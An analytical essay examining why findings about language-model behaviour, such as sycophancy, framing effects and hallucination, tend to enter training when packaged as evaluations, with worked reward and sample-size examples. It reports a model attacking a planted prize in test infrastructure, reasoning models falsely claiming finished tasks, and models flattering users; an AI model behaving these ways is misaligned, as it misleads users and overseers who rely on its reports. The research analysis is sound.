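# Why behavioral findings about AI models become training targets mainly when packaged as evaluations

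## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text and then go through further training that turns them into assistants. They pick up habits in the process, and psychologists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers have described many of these, such as flattering users, sounding surer than they should, and changing their advice when someone rewords the question. The companies that build the models have trained against some of these habits and, as far as outsiders can tell, left most alone. One explanation is that a behavioral finding, meaning a result about what a model does under specified conditions, may change training mainly when it reaches developers as an evaluation (a repeatable procedure that gives a model a score) or as a complaint about a product.

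Sycophancy is the clearest case of a behavioral finding that became a training target. It is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score in training as a reward signal, a number that makes similar responses more or less likely in future. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the older GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model.

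By contrast, no developer appears to have published a training method aimed at framing effects, though they are at least as well documented. A framing effect is a change in a decision when the wording changes and the facts stay the same. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models the same choice in two logically equivalent wordings. The share of trials ending in one particular option was 4.3% with one wording and 68.8% with the other. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers framing and seven other cognitive biases in 45 models, with more than 2.8 million responses. The closest training methods target other problems. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore irrelevant cues such as leading questions, and *Making Bias Non-Predictive*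 (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to reduce the influence of majority opinion on a small open model.

The contrast is odd because the two behaviors are similar. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat sycophancy as a failure of invariance, meaning that the answer changes when something irrelevant in the prompt changes. A framing effect also fits that description. But users noticed the flattery and complained, and a grader can often spot flattery in a single answer, whereas detecting a framing effect requires comparing two answers. Packaging is therefore one of several possible explanations for the contrast.

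### What a psychological study of a model delivers

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) named and set out the research program to which much of this work belongs. It proposed treating language models as participants in psychology experiments. The researcher changes the input, usually the wording or content of a prompt, records the output, and infers something about how the model gets from one to the other without examining its internals. In one experiment the paper reviews, researchers varied the content of logic problems and measured how often models got them right. Like people, the models reasoned more accurately about familiar, believable situations than about abstract or unbelievable ones. The researchers inferred from these results that a model's logic depends partly on what the problem is about.

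The last step, drawing a conclusion from the output, is the hard one. Hagendorff and colleagues want every experiment to start from a hypothesis that the model will do Y if it has property X, and Z otherwise. Even then, Y may have some other cause, which is why psychologists put so much work into control conditions. A model that fails to do Y may still have X, just as a person who gets a sum wrong may still know arithmetic. Models also present problems of their own. A classic experiment may be in the training data, so a researcher who copies it word for word may be testing memory. Small changes to a prompt can change the output, so a result from one phrasing is weak evidence. And many psychological tasks depend on cultural context and unstated assumptions that, as *The Personality Illusion* (2025) cautions, do not carry over cleanly to machines.

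Such a study produces an explanation with caveats. Hagendorff and colleagues said that machine psychology aims at understanding, whereas benchmarks mainly let researchers compare and optimize models. If the packaging claim is right, they defined the field in opposition to the format that gets developers' attention. Distance from industry can't be the full explanation, because four of the eight authors worked at Google DeepMind.

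*The Mind in the Machine*, a survey by Liu, Gong and colleagues, covers 175 papers from late 2021 to early 2025 and sorts psychological theories by the stage of development at which researchers had applied them. It has about twenty entries under evaluation and application, but only three under the later stages of training: working memory, operant conditioning and Thorndike's law of effect. The last two are general accounts of how reward shapes behavior. Published papers are a poor guide to what companies do in private, but the survey suggests that people training models borrowed psychology's ideas about learning far more than its methods for finding out what a particular learner does wrong.

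### Where a finding could enter training

Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict the next word. Developers use it to shape how the model answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) plainly outlines how OpenAI does this.

The model first learns to imitate good responses to a broad range of prompts, written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, a grader (a program, a person or another model) rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Training combines several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval, and their relative weights strongly influence the resulting model. Pres and colleagues write the goal of this stage as maximizing the expected value of REWARD(*x*, *y*), which scores one model response *y* to one prompt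 *x* at a time.

Then people choose between versions. OpenAI's staff test many small adjustments to training separately and combine them into one candidate model, which goes to release review. The review consists of scores on fixed test sets, hands-on sessions in which experienced staff judge how the model feels to use, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of real users. The company compares these users' ratings and usage with those for the existing model.

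A finding could affect training at any of these points. A developer could write new example answers, add or reweight a reward signal, or pick the candidate that shows less of the behavior. A training lever is anything a developer can adjust in this way. Reward signals and most of the release review depend on numbers, but example answers and the hands-on sessions don't have to.

### Six terms on one example

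*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's advice depends on how someone states a probability. For example, "a 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of not succeeding" describe the same bet. The model's susceptibility to this difference in wording is the construct, meaning the property a test is meant to measure.

The operationalization is the choice of tasks and scoring rule that turns the construct into a number. Zhang and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, each with four probabilities and three wordings (neutral, gain and loss), for a total of 2,880 prompts. The model must recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The score is the share of gain-loss pairs in which the two recommendations differ.

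The measured rate of change depends heavily on that scoring rule, even when the construct and the data stay the same. Across seven models, 32.4% of the pairs changed. Zhang and colleagues also applied a stricter rule to the same responses, counting only reversals between "yes" and "no", and got 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were moves into or out of "uncertain". A reader given only the larger figure might think the models were reversing their medical advice, but might conclude there was nothing to fix if given only the smaller one.

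The finding is that, under these conditions, models of this kind change their recommendation about a third of the time, mostly by becoming more or less willing to commit. The evaluation is running the prompts and computing the score. It is also a benchmark, because its tasks and scoring are fixed and others can use it to compare models. Scores ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

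A training target is a behavior that a developer sets out to change through training data, a reward signal or the choice between model versions. Zhang and colleagues did not create one. Their best remedy standardizes how the prompt expresses the probability, without changing the models. In a smaller test on three models, it cut the share of recommendations that changed from 34.2% to 6.7%.

That definition includes the word "deliberately" because a behavior can change without anyone trying to change it. In 2024, Hagendorff and colleagues noted that several human-like biases had largely vanished from newer models, possibly because the models reasoned better or because the test questions had leaked into their training data.

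A training target also doesn't have to match the evaluation used to check it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model faces extremely hard hacking exercises, with an easier prize planted in the surrounding test infrastructure, where the model has no legitimate reason to look. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted prize in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting; Astra never did. OpenAI didn't build training exercises to resemble this test, but it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. The behavior was therefore a training target, but OpenAI didn't train on the evaluation, so the result is better evidence about the behavior than a score on a test the model had practiced.

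### Five degrees of uptake

Asking whether a company "acted on" a finding is too crude, since a company can do several quite different things with one.

| Degree | What happens inside the company | What would show it in public |
|---|---|---|
| Described | Staff know of the behavior and discuss it, without a number | A research post, or a mention in a company document |
| Scored | Someone runs an evaluation for it | A published result for at least one model |
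| Tracked | The evaluation runs on successive models | Comparable results across releases, or a commitment to keep testing |
| Launch-blocking | A bad result can hold back a release | A written rule or threshold; better, a release the company held back |
| Trained on | Developers use a training lever to change the behavior | A statement of what they changed, in a system card or paper |

In May 2025, OpenAI was treating different model behaviors at several of these degrees. It was researching emotional reliance on chatbots but had not yet made that work part of its release process. It had evaluations for hallucination (confident falsehoods) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

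Five months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company had post-trained its default model to handle such conversations better and would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future releases. Emotional reliance was then both "tracked" and "trained on", though OpenAI did not explicitly promise that a poor score would stop a launch. Findings therefore do not all move through the degrees in order.

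Whether a behavior counts as tracked or as trained on can depend on a document's wording, as two Anthropic documents show. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 and slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging or moralizing ones. This is good evidence that Anthropic tracks these behaviors, but the scores alone don't show what caused the change. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explicitly states that Anthropic both trains Claude to treat opposing political views even-handedly and evaluates whether it does, so even-handedness counts as trained on.

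The evidence that evaluations block launches is mostly promises. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that Astra-based models had to pass before wider use by its own staff. This is a real requirement, but such requirements are more informative when outsiders know of a model that failed to meet them.

All of this depends on what companies choose to publish. A company's statement that it trained on a behavior is decent evidence that it did, but silence is much weaker evidence that it didn't. The lack of a published training method for framing effects therefore deserves less weight.

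### Necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful

The packaging claim comes in three strengths, and they fail under different conditions.

In its strictest form, the claim is that no behavioral finding becomes a training target unless it first arrives as an evaluation. A looser version also allows product complaints. One good counterexample would refute either version. It would have to show that a developer changed the training data or example answers because they read a description of some behavior, with no score or public pressure behind it.

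The claim of necessity can come out true by definition. A reward signal is a score, so anything developers train on through reinforcement learning has a score by the time training starts. OpenAI's procedure for sensitive conversations also produces a score before training, because the company defines the problem, measures it, and checks the definitions with outside experts before it post-trains the model and measures again. Finding a score for every training target would therefore prove very little. Testing the claim requires dates that show whether the score existed before the company decided to act. Even then, the answer can be unclear. Researchers had proposed sycophancy benchmarks by 2024, yet OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it withdrew an overly flattering update in April 2025.

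The boldest version of the claim is that packaging a finding as an evaluation is sufficient for it to end up in training. This version already looks weak, because any public, usable benchmark that developers don't use for training counts against it, and more than one such benchmark exists for framing effects. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark built from 24,070 base cases months before the work by Zhang and colleagues. A defender can say that companies need time, which is fair for work published in 2026, or that a benchmark must also be inexpensive to run, credible and prominent. But if any added condition is necessary, packaging alone is not sufficient.

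The remaining version of the claim, the one "mainly" implies, is that packaging a finding as an evaluation makes it more likely to become a training target. Refuting this would take more than a single counterexample. It would require comparing findings that are similarly well documented and similarly harmful, and showing that those not packaged as evaluations became training targets just as often as those that were. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, so the evidence has to come from the histories of individual findings.

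The odds version could also fail if the causation runs backwards, with companies building evaluations for behaviors they have already decided to fix. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance look at least partly like this, since the company built and refined them during a program to improve conversations of that kind. Scores and training would then go together even if the scores had no influence on the decision to train. The most informative cases are evaluations that outsiders built for behaviors the company had not yet made a priority, where we can use the dates to check whether training changed afterwards.

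## How a score enters training, and why some scores count more than others

Developers can use a score to select training data, choose between versions of a model, provide a reward signal, or justify holding back a release. One evaluation can serve all four purposes, but some of these uses are much more demanding than others. A test that is good enough to report in a system card may be far too noisy for choosing between two training runs.

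### The routes from score to model

Training data is a mixture of material such as code, mathematics and examples of refusing requests. Nobody can calculate the best proportions in advance, so developers train trial models on different mixtures, give them all the same tests and keep the mixture whose model scores best. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Nathan Lambert tells students that benchmark scores determine every training choice in the course, including the data mix, the training settings and which saved version of the model is released.

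Lambert, who worked on the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, estimates that a lab tries to raise its scores on about 50 prioritized evaluations and reports some of the public ones at the end. So for a behavioral finding to become a training target, someone has to turn it into an evaluation, and a lab has to put that evaluation on its fairly short list. Outsiders can't see the list because labs don't disclose which public benchmarks they optimized for and which they held out as a check.

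A benchmark can enter training without anyone caring about the score. The practice questions published with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, were for a time good training material. Lambert points out that a lab that wasn't tracking those benchmarks had good reason to train on the questions.

Scores also aren't always enough to choose between versions. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores barely differed, and people learned which one suited them by using both. Labs still have people compare versions to assess what benchmarks can't measure, so an unscored behavior can affect a decision if a tester notices it.

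A reward signal works more directly than selection because it changes the model at every update, while selection can only pick from the versions that training produced. Turning a test into a reward is also getting easier. Lambert describes a move toward shared environments, which are packages of tasks and grading code that developers write once and use for both training and testing. The company Prime Intellect hosts more than 2,500 of them. Researchers who release a behavioral test in this form have already written much of what a developer would need to train on it, which is probably the best mechanistic argument for the packaging claim.

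Of the ways a score can enter training, blocking a release has the least evidence behind it. The GPT-5 system card shows that a bad score doesn't stop a launch by itself. OpenAI found that the main GPT-5 model was worse than GPT-4o at prioritizing the company's instructions over those of app developers and users, and worse by a statistically significant margin at withholding threatening hate content. OpenAI released the model anyway and promised fixes. A score has more effect when the company has tied it to a rule. OpenAI classed its GPT-5 reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards under its own policy. Without such a rule, a bad result may only be added to a list of things to fix.

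### What happens to a behavior with no score

In its simplest form, a combined reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each r is a response's score on one behavior, and each w is the weight the developer gives that behavior. If nobody has built a score for a behavior, its weight is zero.

Suppose a user asks whether a small clinical trial proves that a supplement works, and the model can answer confidently or hedge. Let r₁ be user approval and r₂ be how well the stated confidence fits the evidence. The figures are invented.

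| Response | r₁ (approval) | r₂ (fit to evidence) | R if w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 | R if w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Hedged | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

With no weight on r₂, training reinforces the confident answer. That answer scores 0.06 higher on approval and 0.60 lower on fit to the evidence than the hedged one, but the lower fit doesn't affect the total. The hedged answer has the higher total once 0.74 + 0.90w₂ exceeds 0.80 + 0.30w₂, which happens at any w₂ above 0.1. When w₂ is zero, any gain in the scored behavior, however small, outweighs any loss in the unscored one, even if nobody decided that this was a good tradeoff.

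The example is plausible because developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such models inherit a human preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. Training on the approval score then works against calibration, the match between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right.

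A behavior with zero weight can still improve, because training on scored behaviors can change unscored ones for better or worse. If people had preferred the hedged answer, training on approval alone would have improved calibration. Similarly, some human-like reasoning biases seem to have faded when models became better at reasoning.

### What makes a test usable

A test needs automatic grading to be used routinely in training, because people can't read thousands of answers each time the training data changes. For open-ended answers, the grader is usually another language model, and it needn't be perfect. When OpenAI checked the model that graded GPT-5's factual claims, human reviewers agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI was satisfied with the grader after examining the disagreements and finding that it tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did.

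Cost matters for the same reason. According to Lambert, a thorough run of a modern suite of agent tests, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, can cost more than $100,000, so even a rich lab won't repeat it for every small adjustment.

Noise also affects how much a score counts. The Olmo 3 team ran 14 models three times each on a set of benchmarks to measure how much scores varied between identical runs. The standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, but only 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Averaging ten runs made LiveCodeBench, a programming test, one of the most stable in the set, but took ten times as much compute. As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announcements as noise. A score can also drop from 60% to nearly zero if the model writes its answers in a format the grader doesn't expect.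 Published figures can also change after publication, as Forlini (2026) reported of GPT-6 Astra's launch in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

A test can't help developers choose between candidate versions of a model if every version passes it. By GPT-5, OpenAI's recent models scored close to perfect on its standard test for forbidden content, so the company built a harder set from realistic conversations and planned to stop publishing the old one.

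Finally, developers have to agree on which direction is better for a score to move. Inventing fewer facts is plainly an improvement. It's less obvious whether a model should say "uncertain" more often when someone asks about a 60% chance of success. A model trained hard against flattery can also become discouraging or preachy.

Sycophancy does fairly well by these standards, and framing effects do better than one might expect. A program can compare two recommendations with little compute, models have plenty of room to improve, and consistent advice is generally better than inconsistent advice. Needing two answers is inconvenient, but developers could generate both and score them together. Usability therefore explains only part of why companies trained models against sycophancy but not, as far as outsiders can tell, against framing effects.

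### How many responses a comparison takes

Suppose 12% of the current version's replies are sycophantic and a candidate version brings this down to 9%. How many replies must a developer grade to see the difference? A common standard is 80% power, meaning that the comparison detects a real difference of this size four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of responses needed per version is approximately:

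n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.12 and 0.09, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0009, or about 1,600 responses per version. If the candidate lowers the rate only to 10.5%, the number rises to about 7,000, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed.

These should mostly be answers to different prompts. A model tends to answer the same prompt in similar ways, so 1,600 answers to 20 prompts contain much less information. Giving both versions the same prompts and comparing them reply by reply usually reduces the number of answers needed.

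Psychology experiments commonly have 50 people in each condition, which is enough when the effect is large. The framing effect that Wang and Zhang measured, for example, would show up with about ten trials per wording. With 50 responses per version, a developer could reliably tell a rate of 9% from one of about 30%, but not from anything much closer. Developers spend most of their time looking for smaller differences, such as whether last week's adjustment reduced a behavior by a quarter, and that takes more responses than showing that the behavior exists.

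Studies of language models can be much larger than studies of people because responses cost little to collect. The study of probability wordings by Zhang, Cui and colleagues had 960 gain-loss pairs per model. At best, that is enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points between two versions of a model that change their advice around a third of the time. This would be enough to track progress between major releases, but not to measure the effect of fine adjustments.

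A small improvement on a behavioral test is also easy to dismiss as chance when a lab runs many tests at once. If the lab compares two identical versions of a model on 50 evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it can expect two or three to show a "significant" difference. Lambert says the real product of a good internal evaluation is statistical power. Academic authors who want developers to use their benchmark would probably benefit from reporting how small a change it can detect, as well as how badly current models behave.

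### Why hallucination tests did not stop hallucination

Models kept inventing facts for years, even though hallucination had many benchmarks and users complained about it constantly. This suggests that neither a score nor a complaint is enough to change a behavior. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, explains why the problem persisted.

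Part of the problem starts before post-training. A model that learns to predict text can't find a pattern in arbitrary facts such as strangers' birthdays. The paper's analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

Post-training could then teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is a birthday picked at random. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I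 don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

If two models have identical knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser scores higher on nearly every headline test. A lab can add a hallucination test and train heavily on it, but the resulting model will score worse on most of the other tests the lab cares about. In the combined reward, every term based on right-or-wrong grading favors guessing, so a single honesty term has to outweigh all of them.

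The paper contrasts this with a verbal tic, models' former habit of opening too many answers with "Certainly". One test for "Certainly" could fix the habit, since dropping the word barely lowers the score on any other test. The general rule for behavioral findings seems to be that a single evaluation can be enough when the behavior is separate from everything else the developer scores, but may achieve little when improving the behavior lowers other scores.

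Kalai and colleagues are persuasive about the incentive, but they didn't train one model under each scoring rule and compare the two, so the size of the incentive's effect is unknown. They also go too far in writing that the field can solve the problem only by changing how mainstream benchmarks are scored. A developer can accept slightly lower accuracy, as OpenAI did with one of its own models a month before the paper came out.

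### Making a wrong answer cost something

The remedy they propose is to choose a confidence level t, state it in the question, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero. With probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. To maximize its score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t. A mistake loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, evidently an error), and 9 points at 0.9. Setting t to zero is the same as ordinary grading.

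Many exams have used penalties like this, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the threshold should be stated in the instructions, because otherwise whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher depends on a penalty neither was told about. When the threshold is stated, the best policy at any level is to answer if confidence exceeds it and otherwise abstain. They also want the penalties added to established tests that developers already follow, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, rather than to a new hallucination benchmark.

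Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the scoring rule matters. OpenAI tested two of its small reasoning models on it without web access, the older o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The abstention figures below are the total minus right and wrong answers, and the last two columns apply the penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
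|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.04 | −0.56 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better than the newer model by two points, because it answers practically every question, but it is wrong three times out of four. The newer model makes about two-thirds fewer errors and scores higher at any threshold above roughly 4%.

The larger GPT-5 reasoning model hardly changed in this respect. It answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, compared with 54% and 46% for its predecessor, o3, so it still abstained on only about one question in twenty. OpenAI said that reducing hallucinations was a focus of GPT-5's training, but this evidently did not make every model abstain equally often.

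OpenAI also trained against a related habit, claiming to have done something impossible. Earlier reasoning models had said they'd finished tasks they hadn't, or described images that nobody had attached. The company built exercises with missing files or images and broken tools, and rewarded the GPT-5 reasoning model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. On the company's test with missing images, deceptive answers fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for the GPT-5 model. They fell from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 47% to 17% on impossible coding tasks.

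For an outside check, OpenAI used AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues. It consists of questions that a model should decline to answer because they are underspecified, rest on a false premise or have no answer. Recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains, rose from 0.44 to 0.53. The measures aren't on the same scale, but this gain is small next to the others, and the new model still answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined. The largest improvements came on tests that closely resembled the training exercises. OpenAI seems to have used AbstentionBench to measure a behavior it had already decided to change, and nothing in the system card indicates that the benchmark prompted the decision.

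### Hallucination scores in fall 2026

Since November 2025 the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis has run AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention counts zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right. This gives higher rates than OpenAI's measure, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions. On the firm's definition, o4-mini's 75% on SimpleQA would become 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26% would become 33%.

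When AA-Omniscience launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 53% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 88%. By fall 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which used a revised set of questions, listed hallucination rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

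Outsiders published a score, and within a year the behavior of Google's models had changed a lot. This fits the claim that findings become training targets mainly when packaged as evaluations. But the support is weaker than it looks, because hallucination was a well-known problem long before this benchmark, and we can't tell from the scores what Google changed or why. The new questions also make the exact size of the drop uncertain, though they are unlikely to account for most of it.

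The other companies had the same benchmark but responded to it less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the original questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. OpenAI had therefore built GPT-5.6 Sol to guess at almost everything it didn't know, even though the company's own researchers had published the diagnosis and gpt-5-thinking-mini had shown that a model could learn to abstain. On the revised questions, which model is best depends on whether wrong answers are penalized. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, despite an implied accuracy of only about 59%.

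Artificial Analysis also gives abstention some weight in its headline ranking. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the overall index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Under these weights, cutting the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% adds about two points to the index, while four extra points of accuracy add only 0.4. For a model that knows half the answers and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, one more guess raises the index only if it has at least about a two-thirds chance of being right.

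A company that cared only about this index would therefore have good reason to teach its models to abstain on factual questions. But four of the other tests, with 45% of the total weight, still reward guessing because they grade answers only as right or wrong, and an honest "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Harvey LAB-AA, the firm's version of a legal benchmark, comes closer to what Kalai and colleagues asked for because a single material hallucination loses all credit for the task, but it isn't part of the index. AA-PersonalityBench, in which Artificial Analysis scores models on 30 personality traits, isn't in the index either, though those traits are much closer to what psychologists study.

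## Sycophancy: from published finding to reward signal

### The first tests and the first fix

Most research on sycophancy in language models came from AI companies, and it took the form of evaluations from the start. In 2022 Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a large set of tests written with the help of language models. In the sycophancy tests, a fictional user gives a short biography that reveals an opinion, then asks a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. None of the questions has an agreed answer, so a model whose answers don't depend on the biography should match the user's opinion about as often as chance. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, matched it more often than smaller ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which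 people's choices between answers supply the reward, didn't reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests on Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters raised the share of answers that matched the user's opinion by 19.8%, and increasing it to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Training the smallest model to follow instructions raised the share by 26.0%, perhaps because the training examples didn't teach it to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions. The researchers also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest instruction-trained model rejected these almost every time when the user expressed no view, but tended to accept them when the user claimed to believe them.

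To fix this, they trained the models on example answers. They turned labeled text from 17 public datasets into true or false claims (for instance, that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment) and added a made-up user who agreed or disagreed with each claim. The example answers were correct whatever the user said. They removed claims that the model couldn't judge by itself, because it could only learn to guess on those. Training took from 20 minutes on 64 chips to six hours on 512, depending on the model. Afterwards the models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often, even though the examples contained no matters of opinion. The larger models also rejected the false sums whatever the user believed, but the smallest one began to accept all of them.

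By August 2023, anyone could download a test for sycophancy and a training method that reduced it. Anthropic and Google researchers had scored the behavior, and the Google team had trained research models against it. But Wei and colleagues mention in a footnote that ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary trials. A product team that ran these tests could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to fix.

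In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4, and published the tests as SycophancyEval. When users asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a math solution, the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4. The assistants also went along with users who named the wrong poet for a famous poem, although they could name the right one when asked.

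So whether OpenAI's models counted as sycophantic in 2023 depended on the operationalization, as it did with the two scoring rules for probability wordings.

### Does human feedback reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful answer of each pair, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

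P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight, estimated from the data, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the answers are equal on every feature, the sum is zero and the probability is 50%. The strongest single features moved the probability by about six percentage points, which implies a weight of roughly 0.24, since σ(0.24) is about 0.56. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and people also rewarded truthfulness.

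Six points is a small advantage in any one comparison, but reinforcement learning can still make agreeing a habit because the model receives slightly more reward for it every time the situation comes up.

The problem was starker in the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which the user states a misconception, and had the preference model score a truthful reply and a persuasive sycophantic one. It rated the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because each sycophantic reply was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning,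 but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

Simply adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation given to the preference model made it favor sycophantic replies less.

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) rechecked this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found it weaker than commonly thought. They argued that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so they graded answers in three human preference datasets, including the Anthropic dataset (HH-RLHF), and separated the cases by whether the user's claim was valid. A positive margin in the table means that people more often preferred the more agreeable answer.

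| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin, all claims | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

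In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement was appropriate, but a model trained on them could still learn to agree when it shouldn't. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its votes come from ordinary users comparing answers to their own prompts, and when those users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, they favored the more agreeable answer by a wide margin. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also collect users' verdicts on their own conversations, so Chatbot Arena is probably the best guide of the three to which answers users rate highly with those buttons.

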